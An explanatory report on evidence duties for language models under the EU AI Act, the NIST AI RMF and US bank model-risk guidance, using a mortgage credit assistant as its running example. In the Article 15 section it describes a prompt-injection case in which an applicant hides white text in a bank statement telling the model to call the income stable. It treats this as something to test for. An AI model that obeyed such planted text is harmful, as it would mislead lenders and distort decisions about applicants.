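# Evaluation as regulatory evidence: records and monitoring of language models under the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and bank model-risk guidance

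## Who must produce evidence about a language model, and for whom

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text. Banks, hospitals and public offices use such models to answer questions, summarise files and draft decisions. Regulators want to know whether the models do this well enough, but they rarely test the models themselves. They ask the firms that build or use them for records: reports of tests before release, logs from the running system, figures on later performance, reports of harm, and reviews by people who had no part in building the models.

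For a bank that lends in both the EU and the United States, three sets of rules bear on those records, and they differ in legal force. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every member state, and a breach can lead to a fine. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide that divides the management of AI risk into four functions, including measurement. In SR 11-7, a letter of April 2011, the Federal Reserve told banks how to build, check and govern their models. Such supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners judged banks against the letter for fifteen years, and a bank that fell well short of it could expect criticism. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance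 on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

### A credit assistant and the firms behind it

A bank might buy a credit assistant from a software vendor. When someone applies for a mortgage, the assistant reads the application form, payslips and bank statements and drafts an assessment of the person's creditworthiness. A loan officer reads the draft, corrects what seems wrong and signs it. The vendor pays for access to a language model that another company trained, and adds the instructions, the document reader, the user interface and the safeguards.

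Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider of the credit assistant because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The model developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems. A vendor in California would have the same duties as one in Munich, since the Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market.

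Suppose the vendor tells the bank that the assistant is 94% accurate. That figure alone supports very little. The AI Act has no general definition of evidence, but Article 11(1), on the technical documentation that a provider must draw up, comes closest. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording from the EU's Official Journal, which says the documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies and must give authorities what they need to assess this "in a clear and comprehensive form". A score alone does neither, and to serve as evidence it needs a stated claim, a method, a record that another person can check, and someone answerable for it.

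The claim might be that in 94% of drafts every figure for income and debt matches the applicant's documents. A claim about predicting who will repay would be separate. The method covers how many applications the vendor used, how it chose them, who marked the drafts, and which versions of the model and instructions were running. The record is the set of applications, drafts and marks, stored so that a bank reviewer or an official can mark a sample again. Someone is answerable when a firm, and preferably a named person within it, stands to lose something if the claim proves false. A result can meet all of these conditions and still mislead. For example, a careful test of copying accuracy gives a supervisor almost no evidence about whether the assistant treats applicants fairly.

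### The duties attach to the system

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model is a component, which becomes part of a system once someone adds further parts such as a user interface. The most relevant record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, begins, "High-risk AI systems shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 72, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The model inside the credit assistant may therefore also run a general chatbot to which neither duty will usually apply.

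The model developer also has obligations. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But evidence about a model's general risks does not establish how a mortgage tool treats applicants in Lisbon.

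A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside conformity assessment, or it may have a use listed in Annex III. The credit assistant falls under Annex III. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The relevant Annex III heading refers to essential services, and the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a mortgage or a basic bank account as essential, but not a premium credit card. The mortgage assistant is therefore in the high-risk category. A tool used only for premium cards might be outside it, but the lender would be relying on the heading, because the entry on creditworthiness itself makes an exception only for fraud detection.

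Whether a general chatbot is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, which the Act ties to what the provider says in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of that purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding credit decisions in the terms of service, for example, would not help a provider whose advertising promotes that use. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that many providers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. On this reading, a chatbot avoids Articles 12 and 72 only while its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently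 across everything it publishes about the system. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it gives four grounds for the exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task. It may improve the result of work a person has already finished. It may detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns, as long as it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Or it may carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

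The vendor probably could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that a tool which only writes drafts is doing preparatory work, because the same article makes any system that profiles people high-risk. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. It is hard to see how a draft creditworthiness assessment would fall outside that definition. A tool that only checked whether an application form was complete would have a much better chance of counting as preparatory.

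The loan officer's signature does not change the system's classification either. A summary of the draft guidelines on Mondaq, a legal news site, reports the Commission's view that human involvement does not affect classification because it does not alter the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for systems that are already high-risk.

Even a provider that successfully claims an exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, but under the recitals reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, national authorities should still be able to request the assessment itself.

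### When the bank becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer can unintentionally take on the provider's duties in three ways, and the European Commission warns deployers about each in its draft. The bank might put its own name or trademark on the credit assistant. It might make a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Further training on the bank's own loan files could qualify. Or the bank might take a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot licensed for office work, and use it for a high-risk purpose. With a language model, this last change needs no engineering, and a page of instructions telling the chatbot how to assess mortgage applicants may be enough.

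The bank would then be responsible for the testing, technical documentation, logging and monitoring of a system that somebody else built. Under Article 25(2), as amended in July 2026, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

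The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk system. If a chatbot company writes such a clause, the bank has a provider's duties but no claim under Article 25(2) to the company's test results. Article 25(4) may fill part of this gap, since it requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model or other component for it to agree in writing on information and technical access. It is not obvious from the text how the two paragraphs fit together after a supplier has excluded high-risk use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

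### When the duties begin

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the products in Annex I. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, European technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that month.

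The new dates cover Article 12, which is in Section 2 of Chapter III. The consolidated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of that chapter but nothing in Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73 on post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. Formally, those two articles have therefore applied since the general date, 2 August 2026.

Both articles have almost nothing to apply to for now, because they concern high-risk systems. Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Article 72 also has the provider check continuing compliance with the requirements of Section 2, which are not yet in force either. This reading is an inference from the structure of the Act, not an authority's ruling. But if the articles already applied in full, the vendor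 would have to monitor its compliance with rules that do not yet bind it. The Commission's timetable is consistent with the inference, since its guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the credit rules start.

Under the amended Article 111(2), as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the new application date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. The Commission's question-and-answer page still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, which the amendment has replaced. A system counts as released once the first unit of its type and model is released, so if the vendor lawfully sells its first copy in spring 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks after December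 without meeting the new requirements.

It is unclear how long that protection lasts for a language model. Vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new model can change every draft the assistant writes. The vendor will have to decide whether the replacement is a significant change of design, and the Act gives little guidance. The closest test is the one for substantial modification, which depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in the initial conformity assessment, but a system released before the rules applied may never have had that assessment.

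### Fines and access to the records

A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The higher figure is the ceiling for a large company, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, and since July 2026 for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the ceiling is the lower figure, so a vendor of that size with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million. The amendments added failure to cooperate under Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of finable breaches. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate offence under Article 99(5), with a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so a company can be fined for submitting a misleading test report.

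Which authority can ask for the records depends on each firm's role.

| Firm in the example | Role | Records it can expect to show | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Model documentation; for the most advanced models, assessments of systemic risk | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Software vendor | Provider of the high-risk system | Technical documentation, logs under its control, monitoring data, incident reports | The national market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor |
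| Bank in the EU | Deployer | Logs it holds, its assessment of effects on fundamental rights | The same national authority |
| Bank in the United States | Supervised bank | Its own validation and monitoring of the models it uses | Federal bank examiners |

Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, power to investigate AI systems. For systems that banks use in providing financial services, the Act normally gives this job to the authority that already supervises the bank. That authority can ask the vendor for documentation, training and testing data, and, in narrow circumstances, source code. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can also obtain records, but under the amended Article 77 they go through the market surveillance authority, which must request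 the material from the vendor or the bank where necessary. These bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

If the model developer had built the credit assistant itself, the AI Office would have exclusive authority over it, as it does over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The Office can request information, which a firm may decline to give, or require it by formal decision. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a firm to preserve data. The bank, as a separate company that only uses the system, would still answer to its national supervisor. If the bank were the provider, an exception for financial institutions would keep the system under that supervisor too.

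No US authority has a comparable role for credit software as a product. NIST is not a regulator and cannot demand test reports. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examine banks, and a bank's charter determines which agency leads. Their right to see a bank's records comes from the statutes on bank examination, so replacing SR 11-7 did not end it. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners can inspect some outside vendors directly, but they mostly deal with the bank. A bank that never negotiated access to a vendor's test files may have none to show them.

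## Test reports required before release under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, a vendor will need a file of test results before it puts a new credit assistant on the EU market. Article 9 of the AI Act covers the testing, and Article 15 covers the accuracy and robustness that the tests should demonstrate. Article 17 governs the vendor's internal procedures, and Annex IV lists what the file must contain. None of these provisions sets a minimum score. The vendor chooses the measures and thresholds, and for most Annex III uses it also decides whether the system meets them.

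### Testing against thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a documented process that the provider runs for as long as the AI system is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. After release, it also considers monitoring data. For example, the credit assistant could write an income figure that appears nowhere in the applicant's payslips, causing the bank to refuse the loan. A foreseeable misuse is that a hurried loan officer signs drafts without reading them.

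Under the Act, the provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what it cannot remove, and finally give deployers the information they need to handle the rest. The vendor could use ordinary software to copy the income figure, so that the model never retypes it. It could also link each figure to the matching line of the payslip and warn the bank that the assistant reads handwritten documents poorly. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first.

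Testing helps the provider choose among these measures. It must also show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements. The provider may test at any point in development, and in some cases under real-world conditions, but it must test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

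A metric is the quantity the vendor measures, such as the share of drafts without copying errors. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. A natural reading is a required level of performance combined with a required degree of statistical confidence. Suppose the vendor decides before testing that it must be 95% confident that at least 92% of drafts contain no copying errors. If it tests *n* applications and finds that a share *p* of the drafts is correct, a common approximation for the lower confidence limit is

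*p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The assistant passes with 940 correct drafts out of 1,000, which gives a limit of 92.8%. With 188 correct out of 200, the share is still 94%, but the limit drops to 91.2% and the assistant fails. The formula assumes that the test applications are a random sample of those the bank will receive. A vendor that tests on whatever old files it has cannot rely on that assumption.

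Setting the threshold before testing prevents the vendor from seeing a result of 94% and then announcing that its target was 93%. Because a language model can produce different drafts from the same documents, the vendor would also do well to run each application several times and decide in advance whether one bad draft in five counts as a failure. Article 9 does not mention repeated runs, but a single run probably cannot show that the assistant performs consistently.

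### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. The bank can then try to reproduce these figures on its own loan files.

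The accuracy of a tool that writes text has to be measured in several ways. A draft can copy every number correctly and still omit a large debt or describe a steady income as precarious. Loan officers may also disagree about what a good draft should contain. A vendor that declares only copying accuracy may have chosen the metric on which its product scores best.

Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The vendor could test it by scanning payslips at an angle, changing the order of the documents or adding an irrelevant page, then checking whether the assessment changes. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, including what Article 15 describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a bank statement that instructs the model to call the income stable. The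 vendor would need to put such lines in test files and count how often the model follows them.

Article 15 gives no scale for measuring accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, says the Act does not clearly define these terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not specify a test for vendors to run.

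### What goes into the file

A test report is easier to trust if the provider has a settled way of producing one. Article 17 therefore requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, these must cover, among other things, which tests the provider carries out before, during and after development, how often it repeats them, how it manages data, and which managers and staff are responsible. The system may be proportionate to the provider's size, but a small provider must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

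If a bank has become the provider and EU financial services law already regulates its internal governance, complying with those governance rules counts as complying with most of Article 17, including the part on test procedures. The exceptions are risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The testing duty in Article 9 is part of risk management, so the bank still has to test against thresholds it set in advance.

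The results go into the technical documentation. The provider must complete it before release and keep it up to date, and under *Article 11* smaller firms may present the same elements in simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, of which these matter most for testing:

| Part of Annex IV | What the vendor would write about the credit assistant |
|---|---|
| Point 1 | Its intended purpose, its version and the instructions for banks |
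| Point 2(a) | Which pre-trained language model it uses, and how the vendor integrated or modified it |
| Point 2(g) | Test procedures, main characteristics of the test data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, test logs and reports |
| Point 3 | Expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, known limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Point 4 | Why the chosen metrics suit this tool |
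| Point 7 | The harmonised standards it followed, or a detailed account of what it did instead |
| Point 9 | How it will evaluate performance after release, including the monitoring plan |

Point 2(g) requires "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" matters because a vendor can run a test on twenty versions of its prompt and show a customer only the best result. If the file contains the other nineteen reports, a reader can see how selective the vendor was. The date shows whether the vendor set the threshold before it had the result, provided that it also dated its test plan.

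The breakdown by group in point 3 can show differences in accuracy that the overall figure does not. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test applicants are salaried and 100 are self-employed. If the assistant gets 864 of the salaried drafts and 76 of the self-employed drafts right, its overall accuracy is again 94%, but its error rate is 4% for salaried applicants and 24% for self-employed ones.

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A financial institution that is the provider keeps the technical documentation with the records that financial services law already requires. Member states decide how the documents remain available if a provider goes bankrupt.

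Article 18 covers documents and does not require anyone to keep the model itself. Companies that offer language models over the internet often withdraw old versions after a few years. An official in 2035 may therefore be able to read a signed report from 2028, with its logs, but have no way to rerun the test.

### Who checks the file

Nobody outside the vendor has to read the file before the assistant goes on sale. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include creditworthiness, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision). A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The main exception within Annex III is biometric systems, whose providers must use a notified body if they have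 not fully applied harmonised standards. The Commission could extend outside assessment to other uses by a delegated act, according to the German testing and certification body VDE.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three parts of internal control. The vendor verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the assistant meets the requirements, and verifies that the development process and monitoring arrangements match that documentation. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it.

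This evidence is like a company's unaudited accounts. The vendor wants to pass, and it chooses the test data, the people who mark the drafts and the threshold. But named people sign the reports, the supervisor can request them for ten years, and misleading an authority can bring a fine. These pressures discourage false figures more than they discourage easy tests. A vendor that sets its threshold at 85%, explains why and truthfully reports 87% has not lied, even if the test was easy. A bank reading the file therefore has fair grounds to believe the number and should focus on whether the test was hard enough.

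A provider must also repeat its self-assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change beforehand, as VDE explains. A vendor that expects to replace its language model every year could therefore describe the replacement in the first file, along with the tests that each new model must pass. Annex IV has a place for such predetermined changes. But the exemption in Article 43(4) concerns systems that continue to learn after release, and does not clearly cover one whose vendor swaps in a new model. The vendor would have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which covers only unforeseen changes.

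### Evaluations by model developers

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that trained it, to keep a separate file documenting how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this file to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which for most models are descriptions of the tasks the model can perform, its architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep this file unless the model poses systemic risk.

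The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Under Annex XI, the developer must also describe the evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results in detail.

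Developers can show how they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to sending the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model, with a short extension in some cases. The report must explain why the developer considers the systemic risks acceptable. It must also describe how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. Officials can use the samples to judge for themselves whether the scoring made sense.

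Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. A credit assistant needs no outside test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's commitment to divide responsibility for risk within the company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer must describe this division in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

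Following the Code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. A developer that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means.

Since 2 August 2026, a year after these duties began, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them, up to the same ceiling as for a large provider of high-risk systems. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may demand access to the model's programming interface or source code, which lets it check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's records. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers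 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Test evidence from another firm's model

Little of the model developer's evidence is designed for the credit vendor. The Code focuses on systemic risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. A detailed model report could show that a model is unlikely to help someone make a nerve agent without showing whether it misreads payslips. Signatories send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

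Article 53 requires the developer to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats and the kinds of data used to train and test it. Evaluation results are not on the list. A firm building on the model could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without them. The developer could answer that it has supplied every listed item and that the Act protects trade secrets.

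The vendor will therefore produce most of the evidence itself. It can run a thousand applications through the complete assistant and grade the outputs without inspecting the model's internals. For Articles 9 and 15, this is better evidence than the developer's own scores because it covers the vendor's instructions, document reader and safeguards as well as the model. This approach fits Annex IV, which requires the vendor to describe how it used and adapted a pre-trained model but does not require the original developer's test reports.

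Even with such tests, the vendor cannot easily find out whether its test documents, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, which would inflate the results. It also may not notice when the developer changes the model without changing its name. The Act addresses both problems mainly through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the vendor and its supplier. However, it does not specify the agreement's terms in detail, and a small vendor has little leverage over one of the largest model developers. The most useful terms would be a fixed model version, notice before any change, and answers to specific questions about training data.

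A vendor using a model with published weights can store the exact version it tested and run it again years later. But if the model is exempt as open source and poses no systemic risk, its developer does not have to give the vendor the information listed in Annex XII.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements that someone can check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the citation.

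One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it. The two European standards bodies responsible for it adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A vendor that follows the standard can expect authorities to presume that its procedures satisfy the parts of Article 17 the standard covers. However, the standard applies to the vendor's organisation, so following it does not show that the vendor's assistant is accurate.

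The risk management standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 version sent out for comment, has separate clauses on test plans, real-world testing and test reporting, which would make the general duty in Article 9 easier to audit. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it gives vendors no numerical threshold for mortgage assessments.

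Work on accuracy is further behind. A combined draft on accuracy and robustness began in September 2025, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body. In August 2026 DIN recorded the start of separate projects on accuracy and robustness. It is unclear whether these will replace the combined draft. The accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to specify how accurate a credit tool must be.

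CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) said that a draft that received a positive response at the comment stage could skip the formal vote, with comments going into the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the acceleration measures could undermine consensus. There have also been complaints about openness. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration, but in November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

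EN 18286 took roughly a year from the comment stage to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk standard could be ready in mid-2027, a few months before the credit rules apply, but an accuracy standard that reached the comment stage in spring 2027 would not be ready until after they apply. This is a rough projection from a single case, but a vendor planning its tests for December 2027 will probably have to choose its accuracy metrics without a harmonised standard.

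### Should the law name a number?

A fair criticism of the Act is that providers must prove they meet a requirement it never quantifies. Two vendors could test the same assistant, set thresholds of 85% and 98%, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fit for sale. Both could produce a complete Annex IV file. An authority that thought 85% was too low would have no stated minimum to cite and would have to argue about the meaning of "appropriate".

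The usual argument against a single statutory threshold is that the acceptable error rate depends on how a system is used. A 2% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that suggests which documents are missing, but not in one that reports an applicant's debts. A single figure would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, and it would soon look dated. The Act generally matches controls to the severity of the risk, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* gives examples of this from biometric identification and critical infrastructure.

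That reply is a convincing argument against setting one number for every system, but it does less to explain why the seller should choose the number for each use. A financial supervisor could publish limits on error rates for credit tools, with separate figures for copying income, reporting debts and treating groups of applicants alike, and revise them as the technology improved. Without such limits, the seller's explanation of why it chose its threshold may be the most useful part of its file.

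## How the NIST framework treats measurement

No US federal law requires the vendor of a credit tool to compile anything like the EU technical file. A vendor or bank that wants public guidance on what to test and record can use NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework covers every sector and every kind of AI, so it has no metrics specific to credit or to language models.

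The NIST framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and deciding who is responsible for AI risk. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing for those risks and tracking them. Manage covers deciding what to do about them, including whether to release the system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks the functions into 72 numbered items, of which 22 belong to Measure, more than to any other function. An organisation may choose the items that suit its needs, since NIST does not intend them as a checklist.

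### Choosing what to measure

Under Measure 1.1, the organisation selects metrics for the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Few test reports list these unmeasured risks. Without that list, a reader who finds nothing about a risk cannot tell whether the tester judged it small, found it too expensive to test or never thought of it. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not necessarily mean the risk is high or low.

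A metric also needs a baseline. Whether a 6% rate of copying errors is poor depends on how often loan officers miscopy figures without help. NIST counts the lack of a human baseline among the main difficulties of measuring AI risk, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. Another difficulty is that a component's developer may use different metrics from the company that deploys it, and may not disclose them.

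Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. An expert from another team at the vendor would therefore be enough. The organisation should also consult users, outside specialists and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets it decide how much consultation it needs.

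### Testing the system

Under Measure 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools. For a language model, the tools include the instructions given to the model, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and any program that marks the answers. Changing any of these can change the score, so another tester would need all of them to repeat the result.

Measure 2.3 calls for testing the system under conditions similar to its conditions of use, since laboratory results may differ from results in practice. Measure 2.5 calls for the organisation to show that the system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions of development. A vendor that tested only on the payslips of salaried employees would have to state that the results may not hold for self-employed people. Other Measure 2 items cover safety, security, transparency,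 explanation, privacy, fairness and environmental impact.

Under Measure 2.13, the last item in the group, an organisation evaluates its own metrics and its processes for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The main worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A faulty answer key can undermine it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a case from research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers tested whether agents could predict their own failures on τ-bench, a customer service test. When an agent confidently solved a task but the answer key was wrong, the test recorded overconfidence. After the researchers removed tasks with known marking errors, prediction scores improved for almost every agent.

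### Measuring after release

Measure 2.4 extends monitoring to the system and its components in production. For the credit assistant, one of those components is a language model that another company can update. Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, including risks that nobody anticipated. If no good metric exists for a risk, the organisation considers other ways to track it. The organisation also gives users and affected people a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and incorporates their reports into its metrics.

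Under Measure 4, the organisation assesses whether its measurements work. It checks its results with users and specialists, and documents improvements or declines seen in field data. For example, loan officers might report that they spend most of their correction time on a misleading sentence about job security, which a metric for copied figures would not detect.

Manage 4.1 calls for the organisation to carry out a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning, because monitoring data is of little use if nobody has to act on it. Suppose that loan officers correct figures in 6% of drafts in March and in 11% in April, after a model update. Monitoring under Measure 2.4 would produce those two numbers. A plan under Manage 4.1 would name the person who receives them, the correction rate at which the bank stops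 using the assistant, and the way to restore the earlier model. NIST leaves that rate and the frequency of checks to the organisation. In 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, on current practice and difficulties in monitoring after release.

### Three items applied to the credit assistant

Under Measure 1.1, the vendor would keep a register of risks and metrics. It would list copying accuracy and the reason for including it. It would also list the risk that a draft with a gloomy tone makes loan officers refuse people they would otherwise have accepted. The vendor cannot measure this risk before release, so it would record that it needs data from working loan officers to test for it.

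For Measure 2.3, the vendor would have to find out what applicants actually send. Suppose its first test used clean digital files and found 94% of drafts free of copying errors. At the bank, 30% of applications arrive as phone photographs, and the assistant gets only 80% of those right. The expected figure for the bank is then

0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 80% = 89.8%.

The assistant is the same in both cases, but its accuracy in use would fall below the vendor's 92% minimum.

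Under Measure 2.13, the vendor would check its marking. Suppose a program marked 1,000 drafts and passed 940 of them. Experienced loan officers then re-mark a random 200 of the passes and all 60 of the failures. They find errors in 10 of the 200 passes (5%) and judge 12 of the 60 failures to be correct. The best estimate of the number of correct drafts is then 940 × 0.95 + 12 = 905. This gives an accuracy of about 90.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's figure of 94%.

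All three records would be useful in an EU technical file, but each would need additions.

| Record made for NIST | Where it fits in Annex IV | What the EU rules would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1: register of metrics and unmeasured risks | Point 4 (why the metrics suit the tool) and point 3 (known limitations) | A judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable |
| Measure 2.3: test on the bank's mix of documents | Point 2(g) (test reports) and point 3 (expected accuracy) | A date, a signature, a threshold set before the test, results for specific groups, and the reports on all other tests |
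| Measure 2.13: check on the marking program | Point 4, and point 2(g) as a further test report | A declared accuracy level in the instructions for use that reflects the correction |

A monitoring plan written for Manage 4.1 could serve as a first draft of the plan in point 9 of Annex IV. The vendor would still have to describe the assistant's purpose and version, explain how it integrated the language model, and list the harmonised standards it followed. It could reuse its work under Map for the first two. The list of standards and the signed EU declaration of conformity have no counterpart in the framework, because NIST does not ask anyone to declare that a product complies with a law.

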